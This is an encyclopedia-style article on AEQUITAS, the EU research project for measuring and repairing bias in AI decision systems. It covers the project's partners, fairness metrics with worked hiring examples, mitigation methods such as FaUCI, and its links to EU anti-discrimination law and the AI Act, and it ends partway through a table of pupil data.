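# AEQUITAS: the EU project for testing and repairing bias in AI systems

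## What AEQUITAS was and who ran it

AEQUITAS was a European research project on unfair treatment by artificial intelligence (AI) systems. From November 2022 to October 2025, sixteen organisations in eight countries, led by the University of Bologna, built methods and software to find, measure and reduce such treatment. They tried their tools on six real cases, or pilots, in recruitment, education, child protection and healthcare. *Aequitas* is Latin for fairness, and the project's name loosely abbreviates "Assessment and Engineering of Equitable, Unbiased, Impartial and Trustworthy AI Systems".

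Two unrelated efforts share the name. In *Aequitas*, Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) presented an open-source toolkit from the University of Chicago that audits machine-learning models for bias. It came out in May 2018, more than four years before the European project began. The other effort is a second EU project, on gender and racial bias in biomedical AI. According to Diotima Center's *AEQUITAS*, the Center for the Study of Democracy coordinates it, with nine organisations and money from a different EU programme. The two EU projects are easy to confuse because both worked with hospitals, but none of the nine organisations belonged to the Bologna consortium.

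### Why the EU paid for it

Fairness was already an official EU principle for AI when the project began. The Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019, rest on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability (people should be able to find out how a system reached its result). But developers had no agreed way to check a system for fairness, or to make an unfair system fair. As the partners wrote in *Experimentation playground to assess and repair bias on AI*, the project's entry in CORDIS, the Commission's public register of research grants, "we don't know how to test if a system is compliant".

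Tests for bias already existed, and part of the trouble was that there were so many. When Saleiro and colleagues gave their toolkit to data scientists and policymakers before its release, both groups complained that they got lost among the measures and had no guidance on which one suited their problem. Researchers had not agreed on a definition of fairness either. Much of what AEQUITAS promised was help in choosing which measure to use, for which people and under which law.

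The EU's AI Act was about to make the choice more pressing. This general law on AI, adopted in 2024, sorts systems by the risk they pose to people's safety and rights. It places special duties on the companies that make systems in high-risk categories, such as recruitment and education, and on the organisations that use them. In November 2022 the Act was still a draft, so the project's lawyers had to plan without knowing its final wording.

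### Bias in a hiring system

Suppose a staffing agency ranks applicants for a warehouse supervisor job with software that learned from records of whom recruiters invited in the past. The applicants' sex, age and ethnic origin are protected attributes, which are characteristics on which unequal treatment may be unlawful or unfair. AEQUITAS also treated socio-economic status as a protected attribute. In their talk *AI nel mondo HR*, Caliò and Di Frangia (2025), two employees of the staffing company Adecco, name gender, age and race as the attributes to examine in the project's own recruitment cases.

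AEQUITAS's *Purpose and Scope* distinguishes bias in the data, in the algorithm and in the interpretation of results. At the agency, the data are biased if recruiters mostly invited men, because the software then learns to associate good supervisors with men. Deleting the column for sex may not remove this bias, since career breaks and the wording of a CV can still reveal a candidate's sex. The algorithm adds its own bias if it only minimises the total number of errors, because it will fit the larger group well and the smaller group badly. A recruiter who never reads past the tenth name adds bias in interpretation, because a tiny gap in scores then becomes a large gap in interviews.

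Mitigation, which the project also calls repair, is any change meant to reduce such differences. Before training (pre-processing), the agency can alter the records, for instance by giving more weight to the women whom recruiters did invite. During training (in-processing), developers can add a penalty that grows with the gap between groups, which narrows the gap but makes the model somewhat less accurate. After training (post-processing), they can adjust the cut-off or the order of the list without changing the model.

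The agency still doesn't know whether it has a problem. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the software shortlists 30 men and 15 women. The selection rates are 30% and 15%, a ratio of 0.5. Under the "80% rule", a common rule of thumb that the Chicago toolkit can apply, the ratio should be at least 0.8, so the software fails badly. Now suppose the job requires a forklift licence, which 60 of the men and 30 of the women hold, and everyone on the shortlist has one. The software has picked half of the qualified men and half of the qualified women, so it is perfectly fair by the measure called equal opportunity, which compares how often a system passes over qualified people in each group.

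Even then, a rejection means something different for a man than for a woman, since 30 of the 70 rejected men were qualified (43%), compared with 15 of the 85 rejected women (18%). This illustrates a general result that Saleiro and colleagues cite from earlier work. When groups differ in their share of qualified people, an imperfect score that means the same thing in every group cannot also have equal rates of wrongful acceptance and equal rates of wrongful rejection across groups. Better software cannot avoid this unless it makes no mistakes. The numbers also cannot show whether the licence is a legitimate reason for the gap, or whether women had a fair chance to get one.

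The AEQUITAS partners wrote that ideas of fairness differ between and within cultures, and that a lawful outcome can still seem unfair to a particular community. This was why they brought sociologists, lawyers and associations into what could have been a purely technical project.

### The grant and the partners

Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, funded AEQUITAS through the call HORIZON-CL4-2021-HUMAN-01. University of Bologna's *AEQUITAS* lists the grant agreement number as 101070363, the EU contribution as EUR 3,493,992, and the term as 36 months, from 1 November 2022 to 31 October 2025. Divided evenly, the contribution is about EUR 218,000 per partner, very roughly enough to pay for one full-time researcher each for three years.

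The partners planned to take their technology from level 3 or 4 to level 5 on the EU's nine-level scale of technological maturity. Level 5 means a prototype that works in a realistic setting but is still well short of a product. They wanted to build an experimentation environment, which is software in which a user measures a system's fairness, applies a method to reduce bias, and measures again. They also wanted to produce guidance, which they called fair-by-design methodologies, for people designing new systems. They emphasized repair because they considered it economically unrealistic to replace every biased tool already in use.

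Roberta Calegari, of the University of Bologna's department of computer science and engineering, led the university's team. Two more Bologna departments took part, one in medicine and one in political and social sciences. The university names Laura Sartori, of the latter, as head of the sociological research unit. The other research partners were University College Cork in Ireland, Umeå University in Sweden, and the University of La Laguna and the Instituto Tecnológico de Informática in Spain. ALLAI, a Dutch foundation for responsible AI, worked on legal and ethical questions. Globaz, a Portuguese communications agency that trades as LOBA, built the project's website and lists it among its work in *Aequitas*.

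The cases came from Adecco, the electronics company Philips, the Sant'Orsola-Malpighi hospital in Bologna, and La Laguna, which thus had two roles. Adecco appears in the partner list through its Italian training company, Adecco Formazione, and through Modis Consulting, the group's technology consultancy, now called Akkodis. Having these organisations in the consortium was useful because outsiders rarely see recruitment records or hospital data. It also meant that the pilots were not independent audits, since Adecco, for example, helped run the project that examined its own recruiting software.

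Five associations spoke for people whom such systems might harm:

- Arcigay, Italy's largest LGBT organisation
- Women in AI, a network registered in France
- Period Think Tank, an Italian feminist association
- Rayuela, a Spanish association for economic and social development
- Eurocadres, a Brussels trade-union body for professionals and managers

The project planned for two focus groups to help set the requirements before anyone built the software. One would bring together social scientists, computer scientists and lawyers, and the other representatives of affected and under-represented groups. Interviews and joint design sessions would follow.

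The published work may not reflect that breadth. CORDIS's *Assessment and Engineering of Equitable, Unbiased, Impartial and Trustworthy AI Systems* lists 27 publications, and Calegari is an author or editor of 21 of them. The number of publications is also a poor guide to what the project found out about bias. The list includes papers on pedestrian simulation, genetic algorithms and time-series forecasting whose titles have no visible link to fairness, and at least some of these are probably cataloguing errors. Many of the rest are about explaining opaque models in general.

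In its closing summary on CORDIS, a report to its funder, the consortium wrote that it had "established a reference framework for fair and trustworthy AI".

### The sister projects

The same call funded three other projects on bias: BIAS, FINDHR and MAMMOth. Together with AEQUITAS, they formed the AI Fairness Cluster, which held joint conferences. AI-on-Demand Platform's *AI Fairness Cluster Conference & AIMMES Workshop 2025* announced the second conference for March 2025, and another followed that October. The four projects overlapped a good deal, particularly on hiring, but produced rather different outputs.

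BIAS dealt with the labour market and concentrated on language. SocietyByte's *The Debiaser* (2023) explains that the project's main tool measures and reduces bias in language models for several European languages. An English test for gender stereotypes does not transfer easily to a language in which every job title has a grammatical gender. AEQUITAS focused on decision systems, so it mostly did not attempt this kind of work on language.

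FINDHR, coordinated by Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona, focused on recruitment. CORDIS describes the project's method for auditing recruitment systems, its protocol for monitoring them under EU discrimination and data-protection law, its guide for software developers and its 30-hour course. FINDHR also asked the public to donate data and received more than 1,000 complete submissions, mostly in Spanish. Its partners published code for generating artificial CVs. For someone who only wants to check a hiring tool, FINDHR's documents are probably more directly usable than the broader AEQUITAS method.

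MAMMOth is the project most similar to AEQUITAS. It ran for the same 36 months and also built general software for measuring and reducing bias, the MAI-BIAS toolkit. According to the MAMMOth catalogue, users load a dataset and a model into the toolkit and then choose among modules for analysis, some of which also guide them through mitigation. MAMMOth specialised in discrimination on several attributes at once. For example, a system can treat both women and older people acceptably on average and still treat older women badly. CORDIS's *Adding fairness and mitigating bias in AI* adds that MAMMOth covered networks and combinations of media such as text and images, as well as ordinary tables. AEQUITAS put more of its effort into the steps around the software, namely questionnaires, workshops and the link to law.

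An earlier EU project, the training network NoBIAS, mainly trained young researchers and produced research reports. CORDIS lists reports on bias in algorithms and in their results, with contributions from universities in Pisa, Southampton and Hannover and from SCHUFA, the German credit bureau. NoBIAS did not aim to build a single piece of software that a company could run on its own system.

### The workshops

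AEQUITAS also gave its name to a series of one-day workshops at ECAI, the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence. The project funded the first, in Kraków on 1 October 2023. The editors of its proceedings were Calegari and Michela Milano from Bologna, Andrea Aler Tubella and Virginia Dignum from Umeå, and Gabriel González Castañe from Cork. Their preface, *Fairness and Bias in AI* (Calegari, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2023), describes twelve papers on subjects including a causal definition of fairness, gender gaps in job recommendations and the legality of mitigation methods.

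Only three of the twelve papers appear on the project's publication list, so the workshop was more a meeting place for the field than a showcase for the project's work. One of the three, from Umeå, models how information flows through decisions that people and software make together. This model looks like a forerunner of the Information Flow Model, the diagram method AEQUITAS later used to trace where bias can enter a decision. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* opened a special track for longer versions of selected workshop papers, and four of the five editors ran it.

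Calegari and Dignum stayed on for the later editions. Barry O'Sullivan of Cork joined them for the proceedings from Santiago de Compostela (Calegari, Dignum and O'Sullivan, 2024, *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Fairness and Bias in AI*), and Payal Arora of Utrecht University for those from Bologna (Calegari, Arora and Dignum, 2026, *Proceedings of the 3rd Workshop on Fairness and Bias in AI*). Authors could submit regular papers of up to twelve pages, or short, position and discussion papers of up to six. Under AEQUITAS's *Call for Papers* for 2025, each submission was to have at least two reviewers, and discussion papers could cover work already published elsewhere, so a paper in the proceedings may not report a new result. That year the organisers added cultural representation, generative AI and the AI Act to the workshop's scope.

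The Bologna workshop took place on 26 October 2025, five days before the grant ended. It may have been the last. In 2026 ECAI merged with the larger international conference IJCAI for a joint meeting in Bremen, and AEQUITAS is not among the forty workshops on IJCAI's official list. The numbering skips 31, so one workshop has dropped off the list, but the list doesn't show which one.

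## How the AEQUITAS environment tests and repairs an AI system

The AEQUITAS partners began with a survey of existing work. In 2023 Calegari, Castañé, Milano and O'Sullivan, from Bologna and Cork, presented *Assessing and Enforcing Fairness in the AI Lifecycle* at IJCAI. The survey maps definitions of fairness and methods for reducing bias onto the stages of building an AI system. AEQUITAS's *Innovative Techniques for AI Fairness* describes it as the foundation for the project's methodology and the techniques in its software.

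Citing the survey, Ciatto, Matteini and colleagues (2025) observe in *AI-fairness* that technical work on fairness covers fewer stages than legal and social work. Engineers concentrate on developing and evaluating a model, while lawyers and sociologists start earlier, with what the system is for and whom it could harm. The later framework added those early stages to the map, along with deployment, monitoring and periodic reassessment. The partners first tried to get experts from every field to agree on one methodology. They gave up because the literature was too large and agreement took too long, and instead built FairBridge, a questionnaire that experts can keep extending.

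### From the first measurement to the repaired system

AEQUITAS expects two kinds of people to use the environment at an organization such as the staffing agency whose software ranks job applicants. A business user, such as a manager or lawyer, makes the decisions about fairness and turns them into requirements. A technical user, who can code but may know nothing about fairness, builds a system that meets them.

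The FairBridge questionnaire first establishes whether the agency has data and a working system, data only, or neither. Each answer determines which questions follow, so the business user sees a single path through the branching graph that experts wrote. Some of the questions concern legal issues. By the end, the agency has chosen its protected attributes (here only sex) and its metrics.

The technical user then loads the material into the Experimenter, the part of the environment that people work with directly. AEQUITAS designed it to accept a dataset, an algorithm, the algorithm's outputs, or several of these. What the agency can learn depends on which of these it supplies. From past records alone, it can learn that recruiters favoured men, but not how the software will rank next month's applicants. If it supplies only outputs, it can find a gap between men and women without being able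 to tell where the gap comes from.

The agency measures the system for bias, repairs it and measures again. The second measurement should use applicants whose data was not used in the repair, since a method can easily look good on the data it has just adjusted. The agency then gets a changed dataset, a changed algorithm or new advice on how to read the results, such as having a recruiter personally review everyone close to the cut-off, along with an audit trail and documents for showing compliance. If no repair works, it can switch to the part of the framework for designing new systems and start over.

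Ciatto and colleagues designed FairBridge to inform human decision-makers, not replace them, so an agency could see a system fail a fairness test and carry on regardless. AEQUITAS's communication team therefore put it too strongly in October 2025 when it wrote that "corrective actions are enforced" after a failed test.

### The four standard metrics

In an invented test, the software shortlists 60 of 200 men and 18 of 100 women. The selection rates are 30% and 18%.

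| Metric | How to calculate it | Agency's result | Result if the groups are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | Women's rate minus men's rate | −12 percentage points | 0 |
| Disparate impact | Women's rate divided by men's rate | 0.60 | 1 |
| Demographic parity ratio | Lowest group's rate divided by highest group's rate | 0.60 | 1 |
| Equalized odds ratio | The smaller of two ratios, one for suitable and one for unsuitable applicants | 0.50 | 1 |

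AIF360's *Getting Started*, the guide to an older fairness toolkit from IBM, explains that group metrics typically compare groups by a difference or a ratio. Statistical parity difference, disparate impact and demographic parity ratio all compare the same two selection rates, so a report that lists all three contains only one finding.

These metrics can still give different impressions. If the agency shortlisted only 3% of men and 1.8% of women, both ratios would still be 0.60, but the difference would shrink to 1.2 percentage points. Swapping the sexes would change disparate impact to 1.67, while the demographic parity ratio would stay at 0.60 because it always divides the lowest rate by the highest. That makes the demographic parity ratio convenient for attributes with many groups, although it ignores every group between those two.

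Equalized odds also depends on who was suitable for the job. Suppose 100 of the men and 40 of the women were suitable. The software shortlisted 50 of the suitable men (50%) and 15 of the suitable women (37.5%), a ratio of 0.75. It also shortlisted 10 of the 100 unsuitable men (10%) and 3 of the 60 unsuitable women (5%), a ratio of 0.50. The equalized odds ratio is the smaller of the two, 0.50. The AEQUITAS documentation gives the correct formula, but the sentence above it defines the metric as equal true positive and false negative rates, which is the same condition twice. The second rate should be the false positive rate, the share of unsuitable people whom the system accepts.

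This metric is more informative but more fragile. The agency's 0.50 depends on three unsuitable women on the shortlist, and a fourth would lift it to 0.67. The bigger problem is finding out who was suitable, because the agency never sees how the people it rejected would have done. It will probably use past recruiters' judgements, which may be the source of the bias.

According to the documentation, users should choose between conflicting metrics based on the harm they want to detect. For the link to law, AEQUITAS relied on another measure, conditional demographic disparity, which compares people who are alike in some relevant respect.

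### Repairing the data

Correlation Remover changes the data before training. According to *holisticai.bias.mitigation*, Holistic AI's documentation for another fairness library, it applies a linear transformation to the other columns to remove their correlation with the protected attribute while keeping as much of the remaining information as possible.

Suppose the men in the agency's records had taken an average of 2 months of career breaks and the women 14. Across 200 men and 100 women, the average is 6. Correlation Remover adds 4 months to every man's figure and subtracts 8 from every woman's, so that both groups average 6. Differences within each group stay the same, so a woman who took 20 months off still has a longer break than a woman who took 10. A woman who took no break ends up at minus 8 months, which is impossible in real life but causes no problem in the calculation.

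The method removes only straight-line relationships. If women's breaks also vary more than men's, a flexible model can still use that difference to tell women from men. The method also leaves the recruiters' past decisions in the data unchanged.

### Repairing the model

In adversarial debiasing, the ranking model trains alongside a second model, which learns to predict each applicant's sex from the ranking model's scores. AEQUITAS's *What is Bias Mitigation?* describes the aim as penalising the main model when its predictions depend on protected attributes. The penalty grows as the second model's predictions improve, so training pushes the ranking model towards scores that contain no information about sex. Two thirds of the agency's applicants are men, so always predicting "man" is right 67% of the time. If the second model can't beat that, the scores probably contain little information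 about sex, but the second model may also just be weak. Training two models against each other is also often unstable.

FaUCI, short for Fairness Under Constraints Injection, is the project's own method and needs no second model. Magnini, Ciatto and colleagues (2024), in *Enforcing Fairness via Constraint Injection with FaUCI*, add a fairness term to the quantity that training minimises, the loss:

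L = E + λF

Here E is the model's ordinary prediction error, F is an unfairness score between 0 and 1, and λ (lambda) sets how much unfairness counts. One choice for F is the average distance between each group's selection rate and the overall rate. The agency's overall rate is 26%, with men 4 points above it and women 8 points below, so F is 0.06 if both groups have equal weight. (In training, the method uses average predictions instead of counts of yes and no, because the learning algorithm needs a quantity that changes smoothly.)

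Suppose one model has an error of 0.40 and an F of 0.06, and another has an error of 0.42 and an F of 0.01. With λ at 1, their losses are 0.46 and 0.43, so training favours the fairer model. With λ at 0.1, the losses are 0.406 and 0.421, so it favours the more accurate one. The agency can't work out the right λ mathematically.

If F weights groups by size, a small minority hardly affects the penalty, so Magnini and colleagues gave every group equal weight when they tested sex and ethnicity. Small groups are also a problem because the method estimates F separately on each batch of training records, and a group that makes up 1% of the data contributes about five people to a batch of 500, the size used in the paper.

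The project's FairLib library contains a version of FaUCI with a slightly different formula. FairLib's *FaUCI (Fairness Under Constrained Injection)* gives the loss as (1 − w)E + wF. This is the same trade-off with λ equal to w/(1 − w), so a weight of 0.5 corresponds to a λ of 1. The example code uses batches of 64, so a group that makes up 1% of the data would be missing from about half of them.

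Magnini and colleagues tested FaUCI on Adult, a standard dataset of 48,842 people used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Without a fairness term, their neural network was 86.7% accurate and had a disparate impact of 0.34 for sex. FaUCI raised this to at least 0.8, while accuracy fell only to 85.6%. For ethnicity, it also reached 0.8, with no loss of accuracy. For age, it raised the score only from 0.47 to 0.58, short of 0.8.

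The researchers concluded that FaUCI is superior to earlier methods. For demographic parity and equalized odds, they mostly reran the competing methods' code, and FaUCI generally did better. For disparate impact, they could compare it only with figures reported by two other teams. FaUCI beat one team's result (82.2% accuracy), but the other team reported 87.7%, which is higher than the network achieved without a fairness term. The set-ups probably differed, so the claim is weaker for this metric.

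### Age, and rankings that change over time

Most fairness metrics compare groups, so they don't handle a continuous attribute like age well. The agency could compare people under and over 40, but the result might change if it drew the line at 45. An older indicator, called HGR after Hirschfeld, Gebelein and Rényi, avoids groups by searching for the strongest correlation that any transformation of age and score can produce. Giuliani, Misino and Lombardi (2023), in *Generalized Disparate Impact for Configurable Fairness Solutions in ML*, found it valuable but hard to interpret and not robust. Because the search allows any transformation, it will find patterns in the noise of a small sample.

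In its simplest form, their alternative, Generalized Disparate Impact, is the steepness of the straight line that best fits the outcomes to age. If the chance of making the shortlist falls by 0.4 percentage points with each year of age, a 55-year-old's chance is 10 points lower than a 30-year-old's. For an attribute with two values, such as sex, the measure is the difference between the two groups' rates. Users can allow for curves, and can permit some kinds of dependence on age while forbidding others. The FaUCI paper uses the same name for a different quantity, a weighted average of ratios, and its disappointing result for age was measured with that quantity.

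Rankings pose a different problem because new applicants arrive every week, and a list that was fair in March may not be fair in May. Correcting each list separately could make the strength of the correction vary sharply from one list to the next. FAiRDAS, which Misino, Calegari, Lombardi and Milano introduced in 2023, tracks fairness metrics as they drift over time and adjusts the mitigation to bring them back towards a target, much as a thermostat controls a heating system. The general version of the method, from 2024, also aims to keep the mitigation itself stable, and has been demonstrated on real data from the education pilot. Another AEQUITAS paper extends long-term fairness in rankings to continuous attributes such as age.

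### Turning several dials at once

A single before-and-after comparison shows how a repair worked on one dataset. To find out when a repair would stop working, AEQUITAS used factorial design, a method from experimental statistics. Users can adjust properties such as the type and distribution of bias, the correlation between characteristics and the share of missing attributes. They vary these together to see how the properties interact as well as their separate effects.

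Suppose the agency tests two settings, the share of women in the training records and the strength of the link between sex and career breaks. With plenty of women and a weak link, disparate impact is 0.95. It falls to 0.88 if only the share of women is low, to 0.90 if only the link is strong, and to 0.55 if both are true. Testing one setting at a time would miss the drop below the 0.8 threshold, because the strong link does little harm when the model has enough records of women to learn from.

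Testing every combination of parameters can take a lot of computing time. Five parameters with three values each make 243 combinations, and the user may have to retrain the model for each one.

Real records can't be adjusted at will, so these experiments need synthetic data. A typical generator learns from a real dataset how characteristics vary together, then uses that pattern to create artificial people. The AEQUITAS generator can produce unbiased data or polarised data, which are deliberately unbalanced between groups. The agency could start with data in which equal shares of men and women are suitable, lower the women's share step by step, and apply Correlation Remover each time until the repair fails. It would know exactly how much bias it had added, whereas nobody knows how much bias real records contain. The project also worked on synthetic images, with a technique that produces realistic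 pictures of skin conditions from only a few samples.

The partners planned to validate systems on synthetic data first and on real data afterwards. That order makes sense because data about artificial applicants contains only the relationships that the generator put there, so a repair that works on it may still fail on real people. "Bias-free" is also a relative term, since data that is balanced by one metric can be unbalanced by another.

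### Tracing a decision through people and software

The methods above examine the software, but at the agency a recruiter writes the job description, reads the ranking and interviews the candidates. The Information Flow Model (IFM), developed at Umeå, covers the whole process. *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2025) describes it as a network of "sites", which are states of information such as a CV or a ranked list, and "channels", which are the steps that turn one into another. A channel can be an algorithm or a person. Modellers can collapse a network into one channel or expand a channel to show the steps inside it.

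The model comes mainly from interviews, because official specifications often leave out what people actually do. For a recruitment case, the Umeå team interviewed two recruiters and a developer. Two interviewers independently sketched the flow of information as each person described it. The team then merged the sketches and checked them channel by channel, which can expose inconsistencies and show that more interviews are needed. Next they labelled each step in the flow by type, such as filtering or ranking, and by who was responsible for it. After that, they looked for places where bias could enter.

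Brännström and colleagues define bias as a systematic deviation from what the process is supposed to do, and impact as the real consequences for people. They distinguish the two because either can occur without the other. If the agency's software correctly filters out everyone without a forklift licence, it has no bias in this sense, but it may still shut out women who never had a chance to get one. A distorted score is biased but harms nobody if no later step uses it. The analyst traces bias forwards from where it enters and harm backwards from the person affected. Where the two paths meet, the bias may be a cause of the harm.

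The method depends heavily on whom the team interviews, and none of the three people interviewed in this case was a job candidate. The diagram also can't contain loops. Recruiters' choices often become the training data for the next year's software, and to show this feedback a modeller has to draw the next year as a separate part of the network.

### What is available today

Women in AI's *AEQUITAS Experimenter* (2025) announced the finished tool on 22 October 2025, nine days before the grant ended. The code is on GitHub, and organisations can run it on their own machines with Docker, a common system for packaging software, so they don't have to send personal data elsewhere. The University of Bologna also set up an online version. The announcement lists statistical parity difference and disparate impact as metrics, along with two mitigation methods. Disparate Impact Remover gives every group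 the same distribution on each characteristic, and Learned Fair Representations re-encodes people's data to hide the protected attribute.

Programmers can install two libraries from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The first, aequitas-core, is largely a wrapper around IBM's AIF360 that lets developers add their own metrics and methods. The second, FairLib, includes FaUCI and adversarial debiasing. It had reached version 2.7.8, and PyPI's *aequitas fairlib* lists it with an Apache 2.0 licence. Correlation Remover is not among the three pre-processing methods in FairLib's documentation, but it is available in Holistic AI's library and in Fairlearn, a widely used open-source toolkit. The package called simply "aequitas" is the unrelated Chicago toolkit.

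*Fair Candidate Screening System*, a notebook from a Bologna master's thesis, gives a worked example that combines FairLib's mitigation methods with Fairlearn's demographic parity ratio and equalized odds ratio. AEQUITAS also publishes datasets and experiments in the catalogue of the EU's AI-on-Demand platform. The partners planned to bring the environment into EUSAiR, an initiative for regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of AI systems), and into IT4LIA, an Italian AI computing centre. The AEQUITAS documentation site still carries a notice that the project is "under active development".

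## How AEQUITAS ties fairness tests to EU law

The staffing agency can use the Experimenter to find that its software shortlists women at 0.60 times the rate for men, but it can't tell from that number whether it is breaking the law. The 80% rule comes from American employment guidelines and has no official standing in the EU. Under EU law, a neutral-looking rule that puts women or an ethnic minority at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination, unless the employer can justify the rule objectively and show that it is proportionate. Calegari's *AI Fairness Compliance*, a paper from the 2025 ECAI conference, points out that EU law deliberately sets no numerical threshold for this, and judges look at the circumstances of each case.

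Calegari cites a 2015 case about a Bulgarian electricity company that had mounted its meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district, supposedly to prevent tampering. The EU Court of Justice left the Bulgarian court to decide whether less drastic measures would have worked and how much the practice stigmatised residents, questions it could not have settled with a percentage.

But developers need numbers, especially when they automatically compare hundreds of models and have to pick one. To deal with this, AEQUITAS used workshops and questionnaires for the questions that need human judgement, and adopted a metric that takes some of the context into account.

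### Six methods for the workshops

The fair-by-design methodologies start from different legal or ethical texts.

| Methodology | Basis | What its users do |
|---|---|---|
| TAIRA (Trustworthy AI Readiness Assessment) | Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI | Decide whether to use AI at all |
| FRIA-F (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for AI fairness) | EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and the AI Act's risk-based approach | Work out which rights each design choice could violate, and propose safeguards |
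| PSSA (Prohibited Social Scoring Assessment) | AI Act, Article 5 | Check whether the system is a banned form of social scoring |
| FDCGM (Fair Data Collection, Governance and Management) | AI Act principles on data, the subject of Article 10 | Look for missing groups and hidden stand-ins for protected attributes |
| FMM (Fair Model Methodology) | AI Act requirements for high-risk systems | Audit the model and the process that produced it |
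| FOIM (Fair Output Interpretation Methodology) | AI Act, Article 14 | Judge the outputs in context before anyone relies on them |

TAIRA is a seven-step method that is not based on binding law. Users state the problem, define a solution, identify the people it affects, assess it against the guidelines, apply ethical tests, compare it with alternatives, and document their reasoning. In one of the tests, users consider how people would react if they knew about the system. When AEQUITAS tried the method on the education pilot, participants assessed only one solution, so they skipped the comparison with alternatives, which is the comparison that matters most for deciding whether to use AI.

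FRIA-F gives participants a list of triggers, which are facts about a system's design or use. If a staffing agency trains its software on past hiring decisions, for example, participants ask which Charter rights this could violate and what would reduce the risk, such as an audit of the records or a way for applicants to challenge a rejection. FRIA-F works best late in development, when participants know how the system handles data and don't have to speculate. Article 27 of the AI Act requires a fundamental rights assessment from public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A private staffing agency would usually be exempt.

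PSSA follows the wording of the ban. Users first ask whether the system evaluates or classifies people over time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. If it does, they ask whether this leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. An agency that marked applicants down for unpaid parking fines might be doing both. In the child-protection workshop, AEQUITAS reasoned that unjustified treatment was a concern in the areas listed in the Act's annexes, such as employment and education, and that the hospital system didn't directly affect these. This was a mistake, because the annexes help determine which systems are high-risk, while the ban on social scoring applies in every area. In judging the consequences of the system's warnings to be proportionate, AEQUITAS also assumed that the warnings would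 be accurate.

For FDCGM, ALLAI ran workshops on the recruitment data. AEQUITAS reports that the Adecco workshop covered unbalanced groups, stand-ins for protected attributes, and people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. The project's legal summary still quotes a draft of Article 10 under which training data had to be "free of errors and complete", a standard that hardly any real dataset meets. The final Act requires this only "to the best extent possible".

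A model passes FMM if it completes two audits. The code audit covers the design steps, the training and the tools for managing risk. The process audit covers how much fairness shaped the work, and includes an assessment of effects on rights and society. "Fair" here means that the developers followed a sound procedure, so two models with quite different gaps between groups could both pass.

FOIM is for organisations that use a system. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a high-risk system, which includes being able to understand its limits, resist the tendency to over-trust it, and stop it. Participants in AEQUITAS's workshop examined an intensive-care system's purpose, the source of its data, and how to judge its results. Nobody had built the system yet, so they worked with fictional outputs. The exercise showed that the plans had no stop function, but it could not show whether doctors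 would notice a wrong prediction.

AEQUITAS's *Use Cases Overview* matches these methods to the six pilots. FDCGM is the only method matched to two pilots, both in recruitment, so there is little evidence on whether different teams would reach the same conclusions with the same method.

### How FairBridge turns answers into technical choices

FairBridge is meant to connect this kind of deliberation to the software. In Ciatto and colleagues' approach, legal experts go through legislation article by article and turn each requirement into questions with a set of permitted answers. Sociologists collect further requirements through surveys, focus groups and longer exercises with people at risk of discrimination. Technical experts then attach measurements to the questions.

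In the published example, an organisation has data but no model yet. After it uploads the data, a script lists the columns and marks those that look sensitive. The business user selects the protected attributes and then a general idea of fairness. Under "independence", a candidate's chance of being shortlisted shouldn't depend on sex, which leads to statistical parity. Under "separation", it shouldn't depend on sex among equally suitable candidates, which leads to equalized odds. Another script offers only the metrics that fit that choice. FairBridge can then calculate each metric for each attribute, and the user chooses which gaps to repair.

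Scripts can also highlight an answer in green or red and display a reason for the recommendation. In one example, the question is whether the planned system will discriminate by race, and a script would use disparate impact to suggest yes or no. The script needs a cut-off to do this, which reintroduces the fixed threshold that EU law avoids, and a busy manager will probably accept the suggestion.

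The example also has no question about whether a gap might be justified, and none of its four metrics accounts for context. Ciatto and colleagues describe the example as deliberately simplified and don't claim that its questions guarantee legal compliance. At that stage they still planned to implement FairBridge fully. The University of Bologna-led consortium says FairBridge was in use behind the Experimenter by October 2025.

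### Measuring a gap in context

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed a metric closer to the way European courts reason in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021). Calegari builds on their work. The starting point is demographic disparity (DD):

DD = N − P

N is a group's share of the people with an unfavourable outcome, and P is its share of the people with a favourable one. Of the agency's 100 male and 100 female applicants for the supervisor job, 30 men and 15 women made the shortlist. Women make up 54.8% of the rejected applicants (85 of 155) and 33.3% of the shortlist (15 of 45), so their DD is 21.5 percentage points. A positive DD means the group is over-represented among the rejected.

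Conditional demographic disparity (CDD) makes the same comparison within subgroups of people who are alike in some relevant respect, then averages the results, weighted by subgroup size. Among the 90 applicants with a forklift licence, women are a third of those rejected and a third of those shortlisted, so the disparity is zero. None of the 110 applicants without a licence were shortlisted, so calculating P for them would mean dividing by zero, and the disparity is undefined. It seems reasonable to count it as zero, since they all got the same result, but whoever writes the code has to decide this.

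The test uses an average because, with enough subgroups, some will show a gap by chance. Requiring all of them to be equal would fail almost any system.

Calegari's main additions are for systems that predict a score instead of a yes or no. She rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, applies a grid of 400 thresholds, and treats each threshold as a separate pass-or-fail classifier. A classifier counts as fair if every group's CDD is within a chosen tolerance of zero. FairRateCDD is the fraction of classifiers that are fair, and FairRateDD is the same fraction calculated without taking the context into account.

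She also proposes a "between-group" figure, which subtracts one group's CDD from another's. With only two groups, this adds no information because it is always double the first group's CDD. The two groups' shares sum to 100%, so if one group's CDD is 15.6, the other's is −15.6.

### The example of 9,583 pupils

The paper's worked example uses data on pupils from the Canary Islands, the same data used in the education pilot. A small neural network predicted their mathematics scores, and a prediction of at least 0.45 on the rescaled range counted as favourable. The protected attribute was socio-economic status, split at the average, and the context was the mother's education on a scale from 1 to 4. The shares and gaps below are calculated from the paper's counts.

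| Mother's education | Better-off pupils | Other pupils | Better-off share of unfavourable predictions | Better-off share of favourable predictions | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 3 | 925 | 0.0% | 0.7% | −0.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 1,575 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1,671 | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3 |
| 4 (highest) | 2,680 | 2,724 | 68.8% | 41.2% | 27.6 |
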